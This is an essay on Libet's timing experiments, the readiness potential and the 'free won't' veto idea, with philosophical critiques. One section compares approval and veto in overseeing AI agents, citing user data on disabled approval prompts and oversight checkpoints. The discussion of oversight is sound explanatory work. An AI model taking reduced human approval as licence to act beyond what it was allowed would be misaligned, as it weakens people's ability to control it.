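# Libet's Experiments, "Free Won't" and Agency Limited to a Veto

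## Voluntary movement, conscious intention and the power to cancel

In the early 1980s the American neuroscientist Benjamin Libet asked people to make simple voluntary movements and report when they first felt the urge to move. He found that the brain activity leading up to a movement began before the reported urge. Libet concluded that conscious will does not start such actions but can still cancel them, an idea known as "free won't" that neuroscientists and philosophers have debated ever since. A practical version of the same question has come up more recently with AI agents, software that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, because users increasingly let the software act and step in only to stop it.

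### Urge, intention, decision and movement

A woman is reading on her sofa with her phone face down beside her. It has not rung, but she feels an urge to check it. Her hand starts to move, and she stops a few centimetres short of the phone because she had meant to finish the chapter first. This takes perhaps a second, and most people would describe it as one event in which she nearly picked up her phone. To follow the experiments, we have to consider the urge, the movement and the stopping separately.

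An urge is a pull toward an action. People can have urges without deciding anything, and their urges can conflict, as when someone wants both to meet friends for lunch at noon and to be in class at noon. The philosopher Alfred Mele uses this example in *Free Will and Science* (2011) to distinguish wanting from deciding. An intention is more closely connected to action than a want is. Someone who intends to pick up the phone will do so unless something gets in the way, while someone who would merely like to may never do it. For Mele, a decision is the momentary mental act of forming an intention, even if hours of deliberation come before it.

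Some intentions arise without any decision. Mele describes a man, Al, who unlocks his office door in the morning out of habit. Al intends to unlock it, but nothing calls for a decision, and there is no reason to suppose that he made one. If he had heard a fight inside, he might have paused to consider whether to go in, and then he might have decided. Mele believes that people make practical decisions only when they are somewhat uncertain about what to do, though other philosophers have other accounts. By Mele's standard, the woman probably reached for her phone out of habit, as Al unlocks his door, without making a decision, but her stopping looks more like a decision.

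Mele also accepts that people can have intentions they are unaware of, such as when an experienced driver flips the turn indicator without thinking about it. The psychologist Daniel Wegner thought the idea of an unconscious intention was incoherent. The dispute matters because one can describe brain activity that precedes a person's awareness of wanting to move as an unconscious decision, an unconscious intention, the beginnings of an urge, or just something that makes an urge more likely. These descriptions have very different consequences for free will. Libet himself variously used "decision", "intention", "urge", "wanting", "will" and "wish" for what participants reported.

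Intentions also differ in how far ahead the intended action is. Al forms a proximal intention if he decides to phone Bob now, and a distal intention if he decides to phone Beth tomorrow evening. The woman on the sofa had a distal intention to finish the chapter and a proximal intention to pick up the phone, and she stopped reaching because they conflicted. Participants in movement experiments also have both kinds. They agree at the start to move a finger from time to time over the next several minutes, and each movement comes later, with whatever proximal intention accompanies it.

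*The performance of mind* (2026) emphasizes that people in Libet's experiment had consciously decided to move before any brain signal began to build, and that only their awareness of the exact moment came late. This is a fair point, but agreeing to move at some time in the next minute does not determine the exact second, and the experiments are about how that second is chosen.

### Recording the brain before a movement

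Movement is the easiest of the four to measure. Electromyography (EMG) uses electrodes on the skin over a muscle to record its electrical activity as it contracts. The start of this activity, called the muscle burst, gives experimenters a precise time zero. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record small voltage differences produced by very large numbers of nerve cells acting together. It tracks changes millisecond by millisecond but shows only roughly where in the brain they arise.

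Experimenters usually want movements with no external trigger. Armstrong, Sale and Cunnington (2018), in *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement*, call these self-initiated and contrast them with stimulus-driven movements, such as reaching for a ringing phone. They place everyday actions on a continuum between the two. But people mean more by "voluntary" than the lack of an external trigger. Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, use a list of four features: the person is conscious of the action, it is new or spontaneous, nothing external triggers it directly, and it serves a goal or responds to reasons. A finger movement made on a whim in a laboratory has no external trigger but hardly any goal.

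The brain signal before such a movement is only about 10 to 15 microvolts (millionths of a volt), far too small to see in a single EEG trace because the brain's ongoing rhythms are several times larger. Researchers therefore record many movements, line up the stretches of EEG around them by the muscle burst, and average them point by point. Suppose the voltage at time *t* before a given movement is *s*(*t*) + *n*(*t*), where *s*(*t*) is the same every time and *n*(*t*) is background that varies at random from one movement to the next, with a typical size of σ. The average over *N* movements is then *s*(*t*) plus a remainder of typical size σ/√*N*. If σ is 50 microvolts, averaging 20 movements leaves a remainder of about 11 microvolts, as large as the signal itself. The remainder falls to 5 microvolts with 100 movements and 2.5 microvolts with 400.

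To measure the brain's response to a flash or a click, the experimenter chooses when to present it and averages the EEG recorded from that moment on. When a movement is self-initiated, the experimenter does not know it is coming until the muscle contracts, and by then the brain activity of interest is over. The experimenter therefore has to store the EEG and work backwards from the burst of muscle activity.

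Hans Helmut Kornhuber and his doctoral student Lüder Deecke did this at the University of Freiburg. In *Experiments Into Readiness for Action*, Deecke dates the discovery to 1964 and calls the method "reverse averaging". Their full paper, *Hirnpotentialänderungen bei Willkürbewegungen und passiven Bewegungen des Menschen* (1965; roughly, changes in brain potentials with voluntary and passive movements), describes 94 experiments on 12 healthy students, with 100 to 500 movements in each experiment. The students pressed a key, squeezed a rubber ball or pulled a thread by bending the wrist, mostly at irregular intervals and usually more than 15 seconds apart. A tape recorder stored the EEG with a pulse for each movement, and the researchers analysed the tape forwards and backwards from each pulse.

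They found a slow negative drift in voltage that began, on average, 1 to 1.5 seconds before the muscle burst, and named it the *Bereitschaftspotential*, or readiness potential (RP). Its onset varied across experiments from 0.4 to 4 seconds before movement. It was usually larger over the side of the brain opposite the moving hand, and reached about 75 per cent of that height on the other side. Sometimes 20 movements were enough to show a hint of the curve, but often it took more than 100, roughly as expected from the arithmetic above.

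Kornhuber and Deecke tried to rule out false signals. They averaged random stretches of tape, which should give a flat line, to see how much of the curve might come from the electrodes or the skin. People tend to blink as they move a hand, so the two researchers also made recordings in which a student stared at a fixed point and suppressed the blink. The RP was larger when a student was concentrating on the task and smaller when the student was tired or indifferent, which is consistent with the idea that it reflects preparation for the movement.

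The procedure for measuring the readiness potential (RP) has changed little. The stroke patients in *Supplementary Motor Complex and Disturbed Motor Control* extended a middle finger 80 to 100 times, six or seven seconds apart. Small sandbags on their eyelids prevented blinks, and they were told not to count or hum a rhythm. The researchers averaged at least 50 clean recordings for each hand, each running from 2 seconds before the movement to 1 second after it, and took the mean voltage between 2 and 1.5 seconds before the movement as zero. This baseline hides any earlier drift, so the apparent onset of an RP depends partly on which baseline period the analyst chooses. Armstrong and colleagues split the curve into an early part, which begins 1 to 2 seconds before movement and comes from areas in front of the primary motor cortex, and a steeper late part, which begins about 400 milliseconds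 before movement and is strongest over the motor areas opposite the limb.

A smooth ramp in the averaged EEG curve does not require a smooth ramp before any one movement, because abrupt shifts at different moments would also average out to a ramp. The average also includes only stretches of EEG that end in a muscle burst. Mele points out that such data therefore cannot show how often the same early activity comes and goes without a movement. If the woman on the sofa had stopped herself before her arm muscles contracted, a laboratory using this method would have had nothing to average. On the traditional view, the RP reflects the brain preparing a specific movement, while on the newer accumulator model, it largely results from averaging random fluctuations backwards from the movements they helped to trigger.

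How the RP relates to conscious intention is also unsettled, and two recent studies had conflicting results. Both interrupted people with probes asking what they were about to do. Huang and colleagues had 51 people type as many words as they could from a category such as animals. Occasionally, a tone sounded and they were asked whether they had been about to type the next word. The researchers estimated that conscious intentions arose more than a second before typing began. In the 26 people whose EEG they analysed, activity resembling the RP was stronger before tones when people reported an intention to type. *Probing for intentions* (2025), however, found no relation between the build-up of brain activity before a probe and people's reports that they were preparing to move. Typing a word also involves searching memory for it, so an intention to type may well form earlier than an intention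 to twitch a finger, and the one-second figure may not apply to simpler movements.

### Free will and determinism

Much of the interest in these recordings comes from an older dispute about free will and determinism. Determinism is the thesis that the laws of nature, together with the state of the world in the distant past, fix everything that happens. Incompatibilists hold that nobody has free will if determinism is true, while compatibilists hold that people still could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) distinguishes two incompatibilist worries: that in a deterministic world nobody could ever do otherwise than they do, and that nobody would be the ultimate source of their actions, because the causes would go back to before their birth. Some compatibilists reply that people could do otherwise even if determinism is true, and others that free will never required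 this ability.

A readiness potential that starts before awareness does not settle this. Conscious intentions could help cause every movement in a fully deterministic brain, and they might do nothing in an indeterministic one. Libet's work poses a narrower threat, that the conscious intention comes too late to start anything. The two worries still help in thinking about this threat, because someone who could only cancel actions would seem able to do otherwise, by stopping an action or letting it run, but would not be its source.

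### Veto and approval

The woman on the sofa exercised a veto when she cancelled a movement that was under way and would have reached the phone if she had done nothing. A train passenger who can pull the emergency brake also has a veto. An approval is different because an action does not go ahead until someone says yes, as when a surgeon waits for a patient's signature. Ignoring an urge before any action has begun is neither a veto nor an approval, since there is nothing yet to cancel.

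As long as a person is attentive and quick, a veto and an approval can produce the same results, because both let through the actions the person wants and block the rest. But when the person is distracted or asleep, a system that requires approval blocks every action, while one that allows only a veto lets them all through. A veto must also come before the action can no longer be stopped, while an approval can usually wait.

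Designers of AI agents face this choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) classifies agents by the user's role. An "approver" signs off on consequential actions and helps when the agent gets stuck. An "observer" can read a log of what the agent does, but their only control is an emergency switch that shuts down all of its activity. The switch is a much blunter veto than that of the woman, who stopped one reach and went on reading.

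Users of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, have been moving from approval towards veto. The agent originally asked for approval before each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users switched off all such requests in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. However, the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns (continuous stretches of work) against 5 per cent for beginners. Users had been approving 97 per cent of requests when Anthropic changed the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, so that software checks each action in the user's place (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

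Part of the reason is that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out longer and more complex chains of them, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states. The Consensus recommends human decisions at fixed points, chosen according to how risky and how reversible the action is, and counts monitoring, as well as approval, as oversight.

The power to cancel raises two questions. The first is whether conscious will can only veto a person's movements or can also start them. The second is about people and AI systems. Someone who presses a stop button clearly has agency under a common short definition, "the capacity to act intentionally". But if that person can only cancel what an AI system starts, and can neither begin its actions nor shape them, is he or she still an agent with respect to what the system does?

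## Libet's timing experiment and what it was taken to show

Kornhuber and Deecke had found that the readiness potential (RP) usually starts a second or more before a movement. If conscious will starts our actions, the wish to move should appear at least that early. Libet doubted that it came so early, but only the person who has the wish can tell when it appears. In *Do We Have Free Will?* (1999), he recalled that timing the wish had seemed impossible until he thought of asking people to read the moment off a very fast clock.

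### The procedure

For *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (1983), Libet, Gleason and colleagues recruited six right-handed college students. One had a poor EEG and very small RPs, and the results cover the other five. In his 1999 article, Libet refers to "nine subjects" without explaining the number. The 1983 tables list each session for five people, identified by their initials, and all the timings below come from those five.

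The student lay back in a lounge chair about two metres from a small round oscilloscope screen, with electrodes on the scalp and the right forearm. After a tone, the student had one to three seconds to relax, blink and look at the centre of the screen. Then a spot of light began to circle near the edge like the second hand of a clock, but it completed a turn every 2.56 seconds. The dial had the usual 60 "seconds" around it, each lasting about 43 milliseconds (ms).

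The student let the spot go round once, then abruptly flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand at any later moment. The instruction was "to let the urge to act appear on its own at any time", without planning when to move. Three of the students heard this instruction only in their later sessions. Anyone who blinked had to wait for another full turn, so that an urge to blink would not prompt the movement.

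A few seconds after moving, each student reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move, which gave the W time. When offered several words for the experience, the students mostly chose "wanting" or "urge". They had to report their earliest awareness of wanting to move now and leave out any vaguer thought that they would move soon.

In some sessions students read the position off the dial. In others the spot jumped after each movement to a randomly chosen stopping place, and they said whether it had been at an earlier point than this when they became aware of wanting to move, at a later point or at the same one. The 40 stopping places lay 15 ms apart. If *U* is the latest of them (in ms after the muscle burst), *n* the number of "awareness first" answers and *t* the number of "together" answers, the average W time is

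W = *U* − 15 × (*n* + *t*/2 − ½).

Each stopping place that came after the awareness moves the estimate back another 15 ms from the end of the range. In one series, *U* was 200, *n* was 19 and *t* was 8, and the researchers counted one missing answer as half a point. The estimate was therefore 200 − 15 × (19 + 4 + ½ − ½) = −145, or 145 ms before the muscle burst. The two ways of reporting gave similar results.

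Each series consisted of 40 trials because the RP shows up only when trials are averaged. Every trial had its own W time, but the whole series had only one RP onset. The experiment therefore compares averages and cannot show whether RP onset or W came first in any single movement.

Two other kinds of series served as checks. In one, students reported when they became aware of actually moving, a time known as M. In the other, they stayed still while the experimenter gave a barely noticeable electric pulse to the back of the hand at a random moment, and they reported where the spot had been when they felt it. The researchers knew when each pulse was given, so they could measure the error. Students had also practised on such pulses, with feedback after every five trials.

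### The timings

Libet and colleagues sorted the series by whether the students recalled any planning ahead and by the shape of the RP. They measured RP onset both by eye, as the start of the main negative shift, and by calculating the point after which 90 per cent of the area under the curve lay. The averages are in milliseconds relative to the muscle burst.

| Series | Number of series | RP onset by eye | RP onset by area | W time |
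|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some movements preplanned | 12 | −1025 | −784 | −233 |
| None preplanned | 20 | −535 | −527 | −192 |
| None preplanned, late main shift | 5 | −270 | −517 | −183 |

The famous result comes from the 20 series in the middle row. The RP began about 350 ms before people reported wanting to move, even though they described each urge as coming out of nowhere. Libet (1985), in *Unconscious cerebral initiative and the role of conscious will in voluntary action*, used the RPs from these unplanned movements to set the latest time by which the brain must have begun the process leading to movement.

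Across all 37 series, the average reported time of the urge to move (W) was −204 ms. In the skin series, students reported the pulse an average of 47 ms too early. Libet assumed that they reported their urges too early by the same amount, so he moved W to about −150 ms. This widens the gap between the start of the readiness potential and W to about 400 ms.

The correction weakens Libet's case for at least one student, B.D., who usually placed the pulses too late. Correcting for this error makes his W times earlier. In his first session the corrected W is −360 ms, while the RP began at −400 ms by eye and −295 ms by area. By the area measure, his awareness came before the RP in both this session and his second. Libet wrote in 1999 that brain activity came first in every group of 40 trials, which is true only of the uncorrected W times.

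Even so, these are exceptions. In 26 of the 36 series that the researchers checked trial by trial, none of the 40 W times fell before the onset of the averaged RP. The RP may also have started earlier than they could detect, because they kept only 1.4 seconds of EEG before each movement, and in one series the curve was already rising at the start of that window.

In the M series, the time at which students reported moving was, oddly, about 86 ms before the muscle became active. The researchers suggested that people notice the brain sending out the command rather than the movement itself.

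### The argument

The step from these timings to a conclusion about conscious will needs four premises:

1. The onset of the RP marks the brain's decision to move.
2. W marks the conscious decision to move.
3. Whichever of the two comes first starts the movement.
4. What holds for these finger and wrist movements holds for voluntary acts in general.

If all four are true, the brain starts voluntary acts unconsciously, and the conscious decision comes too late to start them. The 1983 paper's conclusion was more cautious than many later summaries of it. It concluded that the brain "decides" to start the act or at least prepares to start it, and preparing to act is not the same as deciding to act.

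### Does the readiness potential mark a decision?

Mele's main reply to Libet distinguishes an urge from an intention. The recordings don't show that anyone already had an intention to move at −550 ms. The activity at that point could be the start of an urge, or something that makes an urge more likely, and the intention could form only a few hundred milliseconds later.

Mele supports this with a reaction-time experiment in which people watched a Libet-style clock and responded to a signal, taking 231 ms on average. They had agreed beforehand to respond whenever the signal came, so in Mele's view the signal prompted an intention to respond now, which led to the movement within that time. If a proximal intention works about as fast in Libet's task, it arises close to W and far from −550 ms. The comparison is suggestive, but someone could object that a practised response to a signal needs no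 new intention, or that intentions take longer to produce a movement when there is no signal.

Mele also co-wrote a review of this research, *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023). It describes several findings that fit badly with the RP being a decision. In a 1990 experiment, Keller and Heckhausen had eight people count down in threes from 3521 and watched for stray hand movements. RPs preceded even the movements that people had not noticed making, though these RPs were smaller. An RP therefore does not require a decision, unless people decide to make even the movements they don't notice.

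If the start of the RP were a decision that people became aware of a little later, an earlier RP should go with an earlier W time. Haggard and Eimer found in 1999 that the RP instead began later in trials with earlier W times. The timing of a different signal, which reflects which hand is about to move, did roughly vary with W, but Schlegel and colleagues did not find this relationship when they repeated the experiment in 2013.

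Better evidence for Libet comes from electrodes inside the brain. Fried and colleagues (2011) recorded single nerve cells in epilepsy patients who were doing Libet's task. The activity of cells in the supplementary motor area, a region involved in preparing movements, let them predict the coming decision in single trials with more than 80 per cent accuracy half a second before W. But a strong urge would also make a movement predictable, and people sometimes resist strong urges.

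Libet and colleagues had considered a related objection, that brain activity might drift up and down at random and the brain might decide only when the activity reaches a threshold, possibly at about the time of W. They replied that something would still have to push the activity consistently upwards from the start of the RP, and that the proposal would only divide the unconscious beginning of the act into two stages. Their reply assumes that such a push occurs at a definite moment, but according to the later accumulator models, there is no such push.

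The onset of the readiness potential (RP) is also in some doubt. Libet's team reported in 1983 that watching the clock had no detectable effect on the RP, but Miller and colleagues (2011) found that it can make the RP considerably larger. Triggiani and colleagues therefore suspect that the clock made the onset look too early, and suggest that there may be no gap between the RP and the intention.

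### How far W can be trusted

Later studies have mostly confirmed the order of events Libet reported. The 2023 review summarises a meta-analysis by Braun and colleagues (2021), which covers almost 40 clock experiments. On average, W came 122 ms before movement, and brain activity began 479 ms before W. The W average draws on 33 published studies, but only six measured the gap between brain activity and W.

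The exact time is much less stable, with average W times for healthy people ranging from −58 ms in one study to −401 ms in another. In the meta-analysis, asking about an "urge" instead of an "intention" lengthened the interval between W and M by 28 ms. On average, highly hypnotisable people placed W about 20 ms after the movement, while people who were hard to hypnotise placed it about 100 ms before.

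Libet's correction is also open to doubt. Dominik and colleagues (2018) repeated the whole experiment, but without the practice on skin pulses. Their average W was 105 ms later than Libet's, and their participants placed the pulse 193 ms later than his did. Subtracting the skin error from W, as Libet did, would give roughly −245 ms for their data, compared with his −150 ms. How long a person has to react to an urge depends greatly on which figure is closer to correct.

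A more serious worry, which Ringo and Vanderwolf each raised in 1985, is that people may work out W from the movement after they have made it. The 1983 paper had already offered an answer. If awareness of the movement shifted W towards it, attending to the movement should make W later. But when students did an M series first, their W times were about 50 ms earlier.

However, more direct tests have contradicted Libet on this point. Banks and Isham (2009) had people press a button with no tactile click and played a beep 5 to 60 ms after the press. The later the beep, the later the reported W time. When participants saw their own hand on video with a 120 ms delay, they reported W 44 ms later. Lau and colleagues (2007) applied magnetic pulses to the brain just in front of the supplementary motor area. Even pulses delivered 200 ms after the movement shifted W by 16 ms.

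These shifts are tens of milliseconds, far too small to close a gap of 350 or 400 ms. They are still a problem for premise 2, because they show that W partly depends on things that happen after the decision, so it is not a simple reading of when the decision became conscious. Triggiani and colleagues take seriously the possibility that many participants just move, without any distinct experience of deciding, and give a time because the experimenter asks for one.

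### Interrupting people before they move

Matsuhashi and Hallett (2008) tried to time intentions without relying on memory. Their participants moved whenever they liked while tones sounded at random moments. They had to cancel the movement if they were already intending to move when a tone sounded, and otherwise ignore the tone.

The researchers then measured how long before each movement the last tone had sounded. Suppose someone is aware of an intention to move for the last second before moving. If a tone sounds during that second, the person cancels the movement, which leaves a gap in the record of tones that preceded movements. The start of the gap shows when the intention became available to the person. Tones reappear in the record just before movement, when it is too late to stop.

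The gap began 1.42 seconds before movement, about ten times as early as a typical W time. This suggests that people can detect an intention when prompted to check, well before they would notice it unprompted. But the RP in this experiment started 2.17 seconds before movement, so awareness still came after it. Comparing the 1.42 seconds with Libet's 550 ms would wrongly suggest that awareness came first. Nobody was watching a clock, so the clock cannot explain the gap.

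The tones might create the awareness they are supposed to detect. To measure their effects, Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar (2019) compared sessions with and without tones, and with and without reports of intentions, in 16 people. The tones made people act about 300 ms sooner but did not change the brain's preparation. Having to report on intentions did change it, making the RP smaller. The method also needs around 300 trials to time one person's intentions, whereas Libet's clock gives a W time for every movement.

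In a different experiment, Schneider and colleagues (2013) trained a program to predict each person's movements from a live EEG reading, and interrupted the person with a light whenever the program predicted one. In about 30 per cent of these cases, people said that they had not been thinking of moving. The program's false-alarm rate was 15 per cent, which leaves another 15 per cent unexplained. Triggiani and colleagues think that in those cases the brain had formed an intention that the person was not aware of. Given Mele's distinction between intentions and urges, the brain may only have been on the way to producing an urge.

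Researchers have also asked whether an RP is present when people say they are preparing to move. Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues (2019) found signs of one in the second or so before such reports. *Probing for intentions* (Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz, 2025) offers an explanation for that result. Twenty-four students pressed a key whenever they felt like it after about three seconds, unless a tone told them to stop. They then said whether they had been preparing to move. Sometimes the tone came too late and they pressed anyway, and the researchers grouped these trials separately.

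In the 20 students who had a visible RP, brain activity before the tone was unrelated to the answer, and the statistics favoured "no difference" by about 11 to 1. Activity did build up before the tones that came too late. When the researchers combined those trials with the "yes" answers, an RP-like curve appeared, so earlier studies may have picked up movements that people could no longer stop rather than intentions they were aware of.

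Each student gave only about 20 "yes" answers on average, which is few for so small a signal. But if the result holds, it challenges the idea that the early RP is an unconscious decision that people become aware of as it grows. In the best-fitting model, people's answers depended on how brain activity changed in the 200 ms after the tone. If so, even a probe does not simply detect an existing intention.

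### Does the first event start the movement?

The reasoning behind premise 3 is explicit in an exchange between Haggard and Libet. If the conscious intention came before the RP, it could start the brain's preparation, but if it came after, it had to be a consequence of brain activity and not its cause.

Something can be both a consequence and a cause, as Mele's example of a fuse shows. Someone lights a fuse, the fuse burns and a firecracker explodes. The burning helps cause the explosion even though the lighting came first. In the same way, early brain activity could lead to a conscious intention, which then leads to the movement. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the movement would have happened in the same way without the intention, and the order of events cannot show that.

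Mele's example does not restore every role that Libet denied to the conscious intention, because something else must light the fuse. If free will requires a conscious intention that nothing in the brain has set off, an early RP counts against it. It is less clear why anyone should require this. Some brain activity presumably precedes every conscious state, and Triggiani and colleagues say that, as materialists, they would have expected this.

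The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to the idea that there are two separate events to put in order. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), he pointed out that a W report combines a sense of deciding with the sight of a spot, which the brain processes in different places and at different speeds. People might therefore misjudge where the spot was when they decided. More fundamentally, he denied that there is a place in the brain where a conscious self learns what the rest of the brain has decided. If deciding is spread over several regions and several hundred milliseconds, the activity Libet recorded may be the person deciding, and W the point at which they can report it.

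Libet had foreseen the worry that people might misjudge the spot, and he used the skin series to address it. In that series people also matched a feeling to a position on the dial, and they were wrong by only about 50 ms on average. This is a reasonable answer for sensations, but Libet and colleagues conceded that nobody can check the timing of an urge in the same way, because there is no independent record of when it occurred.

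The skin series does not answer Dennett's other point, that a decision may take time. The 1983 paper discusses a version of it, in which the urge has an earlier conscious phase that people cannot remember. The researchers replied that there was no way to test this and no evidence for it. They favoured a theory Libet had developed from his earlier work on sensation, that brain activity has to last up to half a second or more before it becomes conscious. If that theory is right, we should expect a delay before W. But the theory leaves open whether the activity during the delay is part of the person's decision or only comes before it.

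### From finger movements to voluntary acts

Libet chose a trivial action, flexing a finger for no purpose at a moment of one's own choosing, because it seemed to exclude any outside influence and so looked like an ideal case of a free act. At first he and his colleagues extended their conclusion only to other spontaneous acts performed without deliberation. They wrote that the experiment did not rule out a conscious start when people think before acting.

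By 1999 Libet had reached a bolder conclusion, that even after long deliberation the final step, acting now, begins unconsciously. He compared his experiment to measuring the charge on a single electron, which physicists did in one set-up but which holds for all electrons. Other researchers had found RPs before speaking and writing, though they had not timed the wish to begin. In his own series, people who had planned roughly when to move reported almost the same W time as people who had not.

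The comparison is weak, because physicists have good grounds to think that all electrons are alike, and nobody has comparable grounds to think that all voluntary acts are. Libet's participants had no reason to move at one moment rather than another. Triggiani and colleagues call such decisions arbitrary and contrast them with deliberate ones, which people make for reasons. They cite work by Maoz and colleagues (2019) suggesting that the two kinds involve different brain processes, and that RPs found before arbitrary decisions do not generalize to deliberate ones. Deliberate decisions are also the ones we usually hold people responsible for.

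The preplanned series also help Libet less than he thought. He had told the students to report only the urge to move now and to leave out any earlier planning, so their W times could not show how long they had consciously had the movement in mind. Someone who decides at breakfast to resign and hands in the letter at noon may well have a readiness potential before reaching for the envelope, but they made the decision hours earlier.

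Libet did not think that the early RP made the outcome inevitable, even for spontaneous movements. Students in the 1983 experiment sometimes reported suppressing an urge and waiting for another. About 150 to 200 ms remained between W and the muscle burst, and Libet looked for a role for conscious will in this interval.

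## Libet's proposal that conscious will survives as a veto

In *Do We Have Free Will?*, Libet described the brain's unconscious initiatives as "bubbling up" and proposed that conscious will controls which of them end in action. It could do this by stopping a movement after the person became aware of the urge but before the muscle burst. He also held that the veto, unlike the urge, may not need an unconscious beginning. As Mele notes, Wegner agreed with Libet that the brain decides first but thought the opportunity for a free veto was an illusion.

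People now usually call Libet's idea "free won't", though the phrase does not appear in his 1999 article. The earliest use usually cited is a remark by the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran, which *New Scientist* printed in 1998 and Dennett repeated in *Freedom Evolves*. The pun is easy, so others may well have made it earlier.

### The time available

Libet started from his corrected W time, about 150 ms before the muscle burst, and subtracted 50 ms. During the last 50 ms before the muscle burst, the primary motor cortex is activating the nerve cells in the spinal cord that drive the muscle, and the rest of the cortex can no longer stop the act. The time left for a veto is therefore

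150 − 50 = 100 ms.

In these 100 ms, the person has to notice the urge, decide against it and stop the movement. In the reaction-time experiment Mele used against Libet, people took 231 ms to respond to a signal. A veto could be faster, since it doesn't require hearing a signal or contracting a muscle. But it is hard to see how anyone could weigh reasons in a tenth of a second. People who stop themselves so quickly are probably relying on a decision they made earlier, such as to finish a chapter before looking at their phone.

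The 100 ms figure also depends heavily on which W time one uses. Libet's uncorrected average would leave 150 ms for a veto. The replication by Dominik and colleagues, corrected for its own skin error, would leave about 195 ms. The meta-analysis by Braun and colleagues found an average of −122 ms, which would leave 72 ms, or only 22 ms after a correction like Libet's. These are all averages, so awareness may have come too late for any veto in some individual movements. Libet took the 50 ms deadline from what he knew of the motor system, whereas later researchers tried to measure how late people can stop.

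### Why a veto and not a trigger

In 1985, Libet still allowed that the brain might prepare a movement unconsciously but that the person might have to trigger it consciously for it to happen. The person would then be approving the movement rather than vetoing it.

By 1999 Libet considered a conscious trigger unlikely. He knew of no evidence for one, but believed he had evidence of vetoes. He also pointed to voluntary acts that have become somewhat automatic. People perform these without any conscious wish they can report, and the readiness potential (RP) before them is small and short. These acts would never happen if every voluntary act needed a conscious trigger.

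This argument shows that some acts do not need a conscious trigger, but others still might. Mele imagines an experiment in which people flex whenever they feel like it, do not have to report when they became aware of anything, and turn out to be hardly ever conscious of an urge to flex. He argues that this result would not show that conscious urges did nothing in Libet's experiment, where people were watching for them. Some of Libet's students may have treated the urge as a signal to flex, or to decide whether to flex now or wait.

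Mele's own attempt at the task makes this more plausible. He planned to wait for an urge and then flex, but no urges came, so he began silently saying "now!" to himself and flexing in response. A conscious command seemed to set off each movement. Introspection cannot prove that it did, since his brain might already have been preparing both the "now!" and the flex. But Libet's argument from automatic acts does not rule out a conscious trigger in a case like this.

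Libet's wording sometimes suggests more than a veto. He wrote that conscious will "selects" which initiatives go forward, and that a person can consciously accept or reject those that arise in the brain. The Information Philosopher's *The neurologist* reproduces a later version, in which conscious will may either let the process run to completion or veto it. Accepting an action sounds more like approving it than declining to veto it, but all the evidence Libet offered was about stopping actions.

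### Urges that people suppressed

Libet's simplest evidence for the veto was that his students reported suppressing urges during the main experiment. He thought everyone knows this experience from ordinary life, and gave the example of suppressing an urge to shout an obscenity at a professor.

Libet had no recordings of the suppressed urges, because the computer stored the EEG only when a muscle contracted. So nobody knows whether an RP came before them, or how it might have differed from the RP before a movement.

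The missing muscle burst also leaves a suppressed urge with no time zero, because all the times in Libet's experiment are measured from the burst. A student who let an urge pass may have done so 100 ms before the movement would have happened, or a second before, or there may have been no movement coming. The reports are good evidence that people can feel an urge to move and not act on it, which few would have doubted. They do not show that people cancelled a movement that would otherwise have happened, let alone that they did so in the last 150 ms.

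### Cancelling at a preset time

In *Preparation- or intention-to-act, in relation to pre-event potentials recorded at the vertex*, Libet, Wright and Gleason (1983) avoided the recording problem by fixing the time of the movement in advance. Participants watched the clock and prepared to flex when the spot reached an agreed position, but were told to veto the developing movement about 100 to 200 ms before the spot got there. The researchers could then average the EEG around the agreed time even though no muscle contracted.

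For comparison, people in one experiment did flex at a prearranged time. New Humanist's *bad news for free will* describes the result as a ramp that starts earlier than the one before spontaneous movements. This ramp resembles the RP that Libet found when students had done some planning.

When participants prepared to act and then cancelled, a similar ramp appeared. In most cases, though not all, it flattened or reversed about 150 to 250 ms before the agreed time. Libet published the curves of four participants. He took the large ramp as a sign that they had really been preparing to act, and thought it changed direction because the veto had interfered with the last stage of preparation. Some researchers would not call this ramp an RP, because they reserve the term for activity that ends in a muscle burst.

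Mele objects that these participants had no intended movement to veto. The researchers had told them beforehand not to flex at the agreed time, and they went along with this, so they intended from the start not to flex. If they had also intended to flex, they would have been settled on both flexing and not flexing at the same moment, and Mele does not see how a normal person could be. Similarly, a sprinter can crouch in the blocks and tense her legs as the gun goes off without intending to run, if her coach has said that today's practice is only for the starting position and nobody will run.

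If the ramp did not reflect an intention, it may have reflected an urge or the beginnings of one, as Mele also suggests for the ordinary RP. It may instead have reflected just the physical readiness that normally goes with an urge. The participants may also have imagined flexing, and imagining a movement produces brain activity very similar to preparing it. Any of these would be natural in people trying to follow an instruction to prepare as they watch the spot approach the agreed position.

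Mele then argues that the experiment Libet used to defend the veto may weaken Libet's claim that the brain has already decided to move when the RP begins. Part of the ramp before a cancelled movement looks like part of the ramp before a real one. If there is no intention behind it when people know they will not flex, there may be none behind it at the same stage when they do flex.

The strength of this argument depends on how much the resemblance means. An averaged scalp voltage is a coarse measure, and different kinds of brain activity can produce similar curves, so Mele says only that the ordinary RP may not reflect an intention. But Libet cannot easily dismiss the resemblance, because it was his reason for believing that the participants were preparing to act.

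I think it still holds that some kind of preparation can build up until about a quarter of a second before a movement is due and then go no further.

The flattening may show people cancelling that preparation. It may also show them ending it where they had planned to, just as someone who plans to count to nine and stops there has not cancelled a plan to count to ten. The cases without any flattening make it harder to treat the change of direction as a sign of a veto.

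The experiment does not test the 100 ms estimate either, because the participants knew well in advance when they would have to stop and could prepare. In the main experiment, the urge was supposed to arise spontaneously, so anyone who wanted to veto it could not start until they noticed it.

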